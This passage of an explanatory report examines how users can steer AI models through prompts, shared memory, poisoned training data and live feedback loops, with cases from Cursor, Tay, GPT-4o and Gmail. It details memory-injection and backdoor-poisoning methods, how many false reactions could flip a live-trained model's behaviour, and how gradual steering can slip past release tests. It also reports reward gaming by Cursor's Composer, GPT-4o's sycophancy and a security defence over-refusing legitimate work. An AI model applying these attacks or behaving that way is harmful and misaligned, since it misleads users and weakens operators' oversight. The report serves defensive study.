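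Most of these simulations also stop before users discover the consequences. Someone who gives a thumbs-up for a false booking will find out at the restaurant, and may then complain or stop using the assistant. Kongsilp suggests learning from actions such as returns and cancellations, much as Cursor learns from accepted and rejected code suggestions. A return could reveal a failure that the customer had thanked the assistant for, but by then the model might have trained on those thanks for several nights.

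## Influence that remains when the weights are fixed

When the step size is zero, user input can't change the weights, so the attacks described so far would leave a static model unchanged. But users can still steer it through their prompts and any memory it shares between users, and what they type may end up in the training data for the next release. Fixed weights also have a drawback, because an attacker can keep probing the same model.

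### What a prompt can and can't do

In a language model, an attention layer mixes information from earlier text into the signals for the current token. These signals then pass through a second network with its own weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt's effect on this second network is equivalent to a change in its weights. Let W be the network's first set of weights, a the attention layer's output without the prompt, and a′ its output with the prompt. The smallest equivalent change is

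ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose these are single numbers, with W = 5, a = 2 and a′ = 3. With the prompt, the output is 5 × 3 = 15. Without the prompt, the signal is 2, so W would have to be 7.5 to produce the same output. The prompt therefore has the same effect as increasing W by 2.5. For another token, with a = 4 and a′ = 4.4, the same prompt is equivalent to increasing W by only 0.5.

The computer never makes these changes. W stays at 5 throughout, and the equivalent change differs from token to token, so there is no altered set of weights to save or pass on to the next user.

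On a single task, a prompt can do as much as a small lasting update. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), models with edited weights and no examples did about as well as unedited models with eight examples in the prompt. In another test, editing the weights raised a model's accuracy from 40.8% to 59.1%. Adding a trigger phrase to the unedited model's prompt raised it to 59.0%, and adding sixteen worked solutions raised it to 67.4%.

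Prompts work mainly by drawing on what the model learned in training. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat an ideal model as weighing up many possible tasks, each with a starting probability that depends on how common it was in training. The prompt is evidence about which task the user wants:

new probability of a task ∝ starting probability × probability of the prompt under that task

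Suppose 90% of the repositories in CodeBot's training data used 2-space indentation and 10% used 4-space, and a certain kind of line is ten times as likely in a 4-space repository as in a 2-space one. The odds start at 9 to 1 against 4 spaces. One such line in the prompt makes them 10 to 9 in favour, and two make them 100 to 9, or about 92%. But if a task starts with a probability of zero, no prompt can raise that probability. A task that differs substantially from everything in training may therefore require changing the weights.

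Genewein and colleagues also found a limit to prompting on familiar tasks. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A suitable prefix could prepare a network for a coin with a bias of 0.2, but no prefix could fully prepare it for a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails, for example, suggests a fair coin instead. Changing the weights could fully prepare the network for this case.

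The largest models are trained on such broad data that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for them, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. The limit also offers little protection against misuse, because someone trying to get past a model's refusals usually wants it to use abilities it already has.

A prompt's effect normally ends with the conversation because the model keeps no record of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer's program must normally resend the whole conversation with each request. The program can include earlier replies that the model never wrote. An optional test feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers but deletes it within an hour of its last use.

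### Memory that carries one user's words to another

Stored memory makes a prompt's influence last beyond the conversation. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on the memories of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks. A single hostile entry in memory could influence an agent for a long time. Agents that saved and retrieved notes more readily were easier to exploit. Existing defences against hidden instructions didn't cover attacks on memory.

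Companies have already tried this on individual users. Microsoft (2026) reported that some put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling a person's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Its researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but the count doesn't show how many changed an assistant's later recommendations.

If several people share an agent's memory, what one of them tells it can change the answers another gets, without anyone intending harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks how many patients there were "last year", explaining that this means the past 12 months, and the agent saves the exchange. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the count for the past 12 months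 without any warning.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 reasonable instructions of this kind and paired them with related tasks for later users. The agents ran on GPT-4o, whose weights did not change. Agents that answered questions about two sets of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU, saved earlier questions and the code that answered them. Agents in a simulated Slack workspace could see everyone's earlier messages. The table shows how often the earlier instruction spoiled a task the agent could otherwise do, before and after the researchers added a language model to remove such instructions from memory.

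| Shared memory | Tasks spoiled | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well when the memory contained only conversation. In the hospital records, it removed the written instruction but often left code that did the same thing, and the agent reused that code. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which a user might not notice, and 2% were missing answers.

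These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed the instructions to cause errors if reused and chose later tasks related to those instructions. But the results show that an operator can't rely on fixed weights or users' good intentions to keep one person's preferences out of another's answers.

Only people with permission to change a repository can cause GitHub Copilot to save a fact about it in shared memory. Each fact comes with references to the lines of code that support it, and Copilot checks those lines before relying on the fact. GitHub (2026) tested this check by planting false facts that contradicted the code. Copilot's agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case.

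That check works because Copilot can verify the fact against the code. It would be much less useful for the hospital agent, since nothing in a patient database shows what the next user means by "last year". Deleting unused entries also has limits. According to GitHub, the 28-day period may restart each time Copilot successfully checks and uses an entry, so a frequently used one can stay indefinitely unless the repository's owner deletes it.

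An agent can also save rules it has worked out itself. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a defence that learns security rules from attacks and stores them in memory. After learning from a real attack, the defence could start refusing legitimate work while still blocking the attack.

### The next training run

A static model's weights stay fixed only until the developer replaces the model. If the training data for the next version includes users' conversations, ratings or public writing, people can influence that version without changing the current one.

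In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much hostile text such an attack needs. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data, as is done in practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

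The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't noticeably weaken the attack. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data because the number determines how much work the attacker has to do. Earlier research assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of Souly's poisoned documents, 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for the model with 600 million weights and about 155,000 for the one with 13 billion. One person could write 250 documents, and a larger training set gives that person more places to put them.

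Clean text only slightly diluted the attack, partly because ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger phrase and so do little to correct what the model has learned about it. For the same reason, thousands of ordinary Python files did not remove CodeBot's test-folder weight.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

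### Why continual updates may behave differently

In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned text at random through one long training run. A model that keeps learning after deployment gets its data in whatever order people send it, and order mattered in their tests on Llama. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. When they came last, the attack worked with 100 examples but not with 20. If the step size shrank steadily during training, even late examples had little effect.

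Step size also mattered with random ordering. In tests that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest step size and 90 at a sixteenth of that size. An attacker may therefore need more examples if the operator updates the model in very small steps.

Later training can also remove the behaviour. Training on a hundred German questions answered in English cut the language-switching attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. These examples didn't contain the trigger, but they targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, so a developer would have to know or guess what the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues say they haven't shown that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full training that turns a model into a chatbot.

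An updating model could also be easier to attack. Someone who sends it poisoned data can see whether it worked and try again, whereas someone targeting a release may wait months for each result. But many users of an updating model can only rate its answers, not add whole documents to its training data. Hilel's attack on rated answers also succeeded with a few hundred examples, but it used a different training method to teach a different behaviour, so the two results don't establish a common threshold.

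### The disadvantages of a fixed target

Someone who fails to get past a static model's safeguards can try again on the same model. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then share the successful prompt, which will probably keep working until the operator blocks it or releases a new version.

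Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *CLaaS*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, system prompts containing several rules. A system prompt is instructions from the operator that should take priority over what the user says. Another language model played a user who tried to make Qwen break a rule, and was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. When Qwen was not learning, it kept all its rules in 54.3% of cases when the user could send one message, 27.2% when the user could send three and 16.1% when the user could send five.

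If every message had the same chance of success in every case, the figures for three and five messages would have been about 16% and 5%. Qwen did better than that, probably because some sets of rules were easier to break than others and those failed first. The experiment shows that repeated attempts help an attacker, but five messages is too short a search to show how often an attacker would succeed with many more.

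Changing the weights doesn't automatically make a model harder to attack. Su's attack on Tent still did most of its damage when the attacker knew only the originally released weights. Updating offers little protection unless the model learns something useful about the attacks.

Mistakes also last longer in a static model, because users' corrections don't change it. The operator can sometimes fix one before the next release by adding an instruction to the system prompt or filtering the output. These repairs are easy to undo, but they work only if the model follows the instruction or the filter detects the error.

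### An updating model against an adapting attacker

Fallah and colleagues built CLaaS ("continual learning as a service") to train a model while it is in use. They ran Qwen through 100 attack scenarios, in five groups of 20, with up to three attacker messages per scenario. CLaaS stored the conversations and used them repeatedly to update an adapter while Qwen kept answering.

The experiment compared three ways of updating the weights (REINFORCE++, PPO and SDPO) with a version that left the weights alone and put feedback from earlier attacks in the prompt. REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement-learning methods that learn from pass-or-fail scores. SDPO also uses written feedback, which it shows to a slowly changing copy of the model. It then trains the model to answer more like that copy. The table shows how often Qwen kept all its rules.

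| Method | All scenarios, after training | Later scenarios, before training on them |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Feedback and examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% |

The 61.2% is a better guide to how the model would handle new scenarios, because the 75.2% includes scenarios it had already trained on. The lower figure is still more than twice the result from putting examples in the prompt. Fallah and colleagues suggest that examples help an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker needs to break only one rule while the defender must keep them all. Their prompt had room for about 20,000 tokens of feedback and dropped the oldest feedback when it was full, so choosing examples better might have improved the result.

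For each scenario, a trusted program checked whether the model's answer had broken any rule and set the reward accordingly. The attacker could choose what the model saw but couldn't change the scores, whereas Hilel's attacker controlled both. If CLaaS had learned from users' own ratings, an attacker could have given a thumbs-up every time the model broke a rule, and the same updates might have made the model less secure.

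The experiment also measured only whether the model kept its rules under attack, not whether it began to refuse reasonable requests, as happened with the defence that Noor and Jiang studied. Updating also carried risks, since reusing old conversations for longer improved REINFORCE++ only up to a point, after which training collapsed.

Fallah and colleagues argue that a single round of fine-tuning can't keep up with an attacker that adapts. However, they didn't compare CLaaS with a static model that a developer periodically retrains on the same checked attacks. The results therefore show that learning from reliable feedback helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on updating the model while it is in service.

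### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Reach of one user's influence | Persistence | Ease of reversal | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model, no shared memory | That user's own conversations, and those of anyone who copies the prompt | Until the conversation ends | Very easy | Quick if a new instruction or filter is enough, otherwise not until the next release |
| Static model with shared memory | Everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | Easy once someone finds the entry, harder if saved code has absorbed it | As quick as finding and deleting the entry |
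| Periodic retraining | Everyone who uses the new release | At least until the next release | Fairly easy if the previous release is still available | One cycle of training and testing, or less if the operator returns to the previous release |
| Online learning | Everyone the updated model serves | Until later data wears it away, which may never happen on a rare topic | Hard without also losing useful learning | As little as one update, if the feedback is reliable |

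A static model without shared memory is clearly safer on reach, persistence and reversal. A user who gets past its safeguards doesn't change the answers other users get. Adding shared memory removes much of the advantage on reach and persistence, but people can still read and delete the changes.

Online learning's only advantage is faster repair, and an attacker can exploit the same speed. With an update cycle of about two hours, like Cursor's, either a correction or a poisoned update that nobody catches first could reach every user the same day.

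## Products that retrain on their users' behaviour

Cursor's engineers have described retraining two models several times a day on users' reactions. Their posts explain how the training worked but were not written to show how well it would withstand misuse. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements and release a new model every few months.

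### How Tab learns from its suggestions

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor trained its Tab model to show fewer unwanted suggestions, so users' reactions can affect both when Tab makes a suggestion and what it suggests. An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add a filter. In 2022 an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot had such a filter, a small classifier with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%.

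The training uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × ∇log π)

Here π is the probability the model gave to the action it took. A positive reward makes that action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The formula holds only for actions chosen by the current weights. After each update, the old data come from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect users' reactions to it. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

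The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

### How few people could change a suggestion

Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simple example. Tab gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

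0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore show the suggestion when p is above 25% and stay silent otherwise.

Now suppose ordinary users accept a certain suggestion 22% of the time, so Tab should learn to hide it. A group that wants it shown accepts it every time. If the group supplies a share x of the responses, the overall acceptance rate is

x + 0.22(1 − x) = 0.22 + 0.78x

This passes 25% when x is above 0.03/0.78, or about 3.85%, so a group with 3.9% of the responses would reverse the decision. The table gives the break-even share for other suggestions, including ones a group wants to hide by always rejecting them.

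| Ordinary users accept | The group wants the suggestion | Share of responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Shown | 16.7% |
| 20% | Shown | 6.3% |
| 24% | Shown | 1.3% |
| 28% | Hidden | 10.7% |
| 50% | Hidden | 50% |

Promoting a suggestion that is 3 points below the threshold takes a much smaller group than hiding one that is 3 points above it. Ordinary users accept 22% of the time, so someone who always accepts differs from them much more than someone who always rejects.

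The 22% in this illustration is invented, and Tab's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

The break-even share also says nothing about speed. Let s be the probability that Tab shows the suggestion, and suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of showing it. The average push on that weight per request is then proportional to

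s(1 − s)(p − 0.25)

With 3.9% of the responses, the group raises p to 25.04%, and the push is almost zero. To drive the suggestion up as fast as ordinary users would drive it down, the group has to raise p to 28%, which takes 7.7% of the responses. As with ratings, the push is weakest when the model almost always or almost never makes the suggestion, so either outcome would be slow to reverse after the group leaves.

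The responses that matter most are those to the suggestion in question and to others the model treats as similar. If Tab shows a suggestion about an obscure library only 50 times between updates, two false acceptances are enough to raise its expected acceptance rate from 22% to 25.1%. Falsifying 3.9% of all responses would be out of reach, because Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, and 3.9% of those is 1.3 million.

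An operator would struggle to notice the attacker's responses, because with 50 honest responses and a true rate of 22%, chance alone pushes the observed rate above 25% about three times in ten. But the attacker has to keep going for many cycles, because one update moves the model only slightly and honest responses to similar libraries may pull it back.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a whole task. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how a user's reaction reaches the weights:

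1. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the reactions into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint.

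The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions in a day.

The company already trains Composer in simulated coding environments. It added live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. This reasoning agrees with the studies that found simulated customers too cooperative. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

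The first two figures measure how users reacted, and they would also improve if Composer wrote insecure code that nobody noticed. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder, because real users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. They say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, because programmers can see whether code runs but often can't tell whether it is safe, just as Kongsilp's simulated customers couldn't see the booking database.

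### Two faults in the reward

Cursor reports two cases in which training on users' live reactions made Composer worse at its job. Both resulted from the design of the reward, not from a deliberate attack like the one in which users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

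A small calculation shows how discarding data can have this effect. Suppose CodeBot faces a task it can't do. It attempts an edit 90% of the time, which always fails and earns −1, and makes a broken call 10% of the time, which the system discards. Each failed edit makes editing less likely, so a broken call, the only alternative, becomes more likely. With a step size of 1 and the average update applied at each step, broken calls rise to 30% after ten updates and 80% after twenty, although the system has never rewarded one. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

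The second fault was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

Tab's reward is similar, since showing nothing earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns less than 0. Tab is meant to hold back bad suggestions, because the programmer loses little when it shows nothing, but an agent that avoids hard tasks fails at what people use it for.

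Cursor's plans could also change how much influence each user has. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often but to concern a complete result, so each reaction would probably count for more. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each employee would supply a much larger share of the data for such a version, but the effects would stay inside the organisation if the version had its own weights.

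### What changed at Cursor in 2026

Cursor's models and ownership changed considerably during the year. In March, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described a successor trained first on more text and code and then by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 was trained the same way, in a simulated version of Cursor's tools, and lists the additional training data as undisclosed. On 8 July, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to the company's documentation, recorded that the pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 had been removed.

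SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's help page *Grok 4.5*, from about that time, describes Grok 4.5 as the flagship model and Composer as still available for everyday coding. By early November, the model menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but not Composer. On 30 November, Cursor became Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The existing editor, saved agent sessions and models from other companies still work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Cursor更名Grok Build*, 2026).

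None of this shows whether either live training loop is still running. A company can change a name or menu without changing how it trains its models, and training in simulation doesn't rule out live training, since Cursor used both for Composer. The published figures describe the loops as they were when the engineers wrote about them.

The two posts also leave out most of what an outsider would need to estimate an attacker's chances. They don't give the full reward formulas, the step sizes, the number of accounts contributing to a batch or the size of regression that would block a release. Neither mentions a limit on one account's share of the data, a filter for hostile reactions or a procedure for returning to an earlier checkpoint, though Cursor may have all three.

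### The same kind of loop elsewhere

Anyone with suitable hardware can now build a similar loop. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents public software that trains a language model while people use it through OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on their own devices. The model runs on a server, which treats each new message from the user as a reaction to the model's previous answer.

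A second model, the judge, reads the answer and the reaction and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reaction contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a short hint. Like SDPO, the system then trains the answering model to respond more as it would with the hint in its prompt. The server keeps answering during training and switches to the new weights at set points.

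Repeated voting guards against the judge's occasional mistakes but not against a dishonest user, because every vote is about the same reply. The system also limits how much any single token can contribute to an update. Wang and colleagues introduced this limit to keep training stable, but it should also reduce the effect of a single extreme correction from an attacker.

In tests with simulated users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. This is convenient for someone who runs a private copy. The software can also serve several people at once. It labels their sessions to keep the conversations separate, but all the users share the same model weights.

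Recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements a person sees, can update faster still. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described one in *Monolith* (2022). It trains continuously on users' actions, such as clicks, and copies changed weights to the live service within minutes. It keeps a separate set of weights for each user and each item, so clicks on a video mainly change that video's weights. Those weights then help decide who else sees the video. A new video has few clicks, so a small group can supply most of them.

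*Monolith* also drops the weights of items that appear too rarely or that nobody has used for some time. ByteDance's engineers did this to save memory, but as a result, a few clicks on an unknown item may have no effect.

### Which safeguards slow steering could pass

Cursor uses large batches because users' reactions are a noisy signal. Large batches, like small training steps, reduce the effect of a sudden burst of activity from one account, but not of a sustained campaign. Even a batch of billions of tokens may contain only a few interactions about an obscure library.

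Tests before release should catch a checkpoint that has become generally worse, but they can miss gradual change if the operator compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. Suppose CodeBot refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the operator tests each checkpoint on a fresh sample of 1,000 of them. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 points, so the operator has to tolerate small falls. If users' reactions lower the true refusal rate by 0.1 points per release, no single fall stands out. With a release every five hours, the rate drops by about 14 points in 30 days (144 releases). An operator who compared each checkpoint with the original model would probably notice the decline within a week.

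The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed drift limits that use this kind of fixed comparison and trigger automatic re-testing once the model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. The Initiative acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea, and the way distance is measured matters a great deal. A limit on how far the weights move could miss a narrow change, such as the 0.2 shift in a single weight that gave CodeBot its odd habit with Python test files. A limit based on test answers covers only the subjects in the test.

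Useful learning also moves the model away from its starting point, so a system that no one was manipulating would reach the limit too. If CodeBot then passed a new evaluation and the operator started measuring drift from the new version, the limit would move with the model. Kloft and Laskov's attacker exploited a boundary that moved in the same way.

More frequent testing also gives a model more chances to learn from the tests. The Oxford piece warns that a model that learns from everything it sees may get better at passing its evaluations. An operator can avoid this by testing a separate copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data.

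Monitoring worked for Cursor when Composer stopped editing, because the change was large and affected a figure that the company tracked across all its users. Monitoring would be much less sensitive to a narrow change. If one particular suggestion made up one in 100,000 of those Tab shows, and users went from always rejecting it to always accepting it, the overall acceptance rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

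An operator that finds a problem can restore an earlier checkpoint. If the steering began ten days before anyone noticed, a service that updates its model every five hours would have to discard 48 releases. Update logs, another of the Oxford proposals, would record what the model learned from its users. If they also recorded which accounts the data came from, the operator could work out when the steering started and who contributed to it.

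If the operator then restores the old checkpoint and repeats the later training without the suspect accounts, the remaining data will not match the repaired model's behaviour. The honest users in those ten days were reacting to a model that the steering had already changed. Jackson and colleagues say that training on mismatched data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far. Collecting new reactions may be safer, although it takes longer.

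The Oxford piece also suggests separating the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Composer's training adjusts all the weights, so the model itself has no such separation. A fixed filter outside the model would provide some separation, but only for the kinds of output it can recognise.

Steering is most likely to get past all of these checks if it concerns a narrow subject, comes from accounts that look ordinary and leaves other users satisfied. A few dozen programmers who sincerely prefer one obscure library, and accept it whenever CodeBot suggests it, would meet all three conditions without sending any false feedback. This conclusion is based on the arithmetic and on experiments with small models, not on a trial against a live product's release checks.

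An operator could make this harder by ignoring reactions on a rare subject until enough unrelated accounts have reacted. CodeBot would then be slower to learn about new and specialised libraries, where a model with fixed weights is most likely to be out of date.

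## Incidents blamed on learning from users

The incidents that made the news were sudden and easy to see, whereas a few dozen programmers quietly promoting a library would probably go unreported. In the most famous incident, there is little evidence that the model learned anything from its users. Useful questions about each incident are whether users' input changed the weights, how many people that took, how anyone noticed, and how the company undid it.

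### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Within a day it had posted racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. People usually say that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist.

Users dictated much of Tay's worst text. Anyone could write "repeat after me", and Tay would post whatever followed. The Verge (2016) searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest had been dictated this way. The software blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and posts on the message board 4chan. People on 4chan had been provoking Tay since 11:00, more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

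A bot can repeat a sentence without learning from it. In 2015, for example, Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*, according to Fortune (2016). An ordinary prompt affects only its own conversation, but what users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to say could reach other people, because Tay posted in public and users shared screenshots.

The blog's author first wrote that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations. The author then searched for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim.

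Tay also wrote some offensive replies that users hadn't dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay might have picked this up from the day's abuse, but the blogger thought it looked like a typical mistake by a program that joins related words from a large collection of text. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now" within the same 15 hours, which doesn't look like a steady drift. To show that Tay had learned from the abuse, someone would have had to ask it the same neutral questions before and after, from accounts that took no part. Neither article makes that comparison, and Microsoft deleted many of the tweets that might have helped.

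Microsoft disclosed very little about how Tay updated. At launch, it said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, which could mean it stored notes instead of changing its weights. After the incident, Microsoft told reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". According to DW's *A racist machine*, Microsoft also blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". It is unclear from these statements what Tay updated, how often, or whether one user's words could change the replies another user got.

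A commenter on the blog who claimed to have worked on Tay said it was a search engine. If so, Tay could have learned phrases by storing them, without changing any weights, but nobody has verified the comment.

Catalogues of attacks describe the Tay incident with more certainty than this evidence supports. Hack Liberty's copy of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix lists Tay as a case of poisoned training data and cites only Microsoft's blog post. PromptRiskDB, which draws on the MITRE ATLAS collection, states that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, but the blog's author looked for signs of this and found none.

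Microsoft also blocked users who had provoked the tweets, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. According to Know Your Meme, Microsoft later reactivated Tay by mistake, and the bot sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before going offline again.

The same blog post has a clearer, though unverified, example of learning. It quotes a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after launch. The developer traced this to one abusive user in the logs and left the bot running. After a few months of conversations with other people, it was much less racist but still lapsed occasionally.

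### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In OpenAI's case, users' reactions did help to change the model's weights. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

This was periodic retraining, and nobody has alleged an attack. OpenAI trains each new version with rewards from several sources, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

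OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also blamed changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

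A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose CodeBot can review a user's code honestly or flatteringly. Its main reward puts the honest review ahead by 0.4, and each of three new rewards puts the flattering one ahead by 0.6. Every new reward gets a weight of 0.15, taken from the main one:

| New rewards | Lead of the honest review |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| One | 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.25 |
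| Two | 0.70 × 0.4 − 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.10 |
| Three | 0.55 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.05 |

If a developer tested each new reward separately, the honest review would score highest every time. Not all of OpenAI's changes were rewards, and the company published no weights, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

How much of the flattery came from the ratings is unknown. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without the ratings reward. Neither account includes such a test or the number of people whose ratings went into the reward.

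OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on that result.

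That last test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the model. If people rate flattering answers higher, both the reward and the test will favour flattery.

OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days of the full release, from early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

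The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when ratings looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

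Spammers have an obvious motive to mislead a filter that learns from users, and Google has described how they tried to exploit its own. *The War Against Spam*, a paper from about 2007 by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Google counted spam and legitimate mail from each sending address and domain, using automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Google turned these counts into a reputation score and sent mail from senders with very low scores straight to spam.

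The score could change very quickly, and Taylor and colleagues called it a simple form of online learning. Users' clicks also supplied training data for a separate system that learned filtering rules. Taylor and colleagues argued that a filter has to learn fast from few examples because a spam campaign can change hourly. Learning fast from few examples also helps a spammer who supplies some of them.

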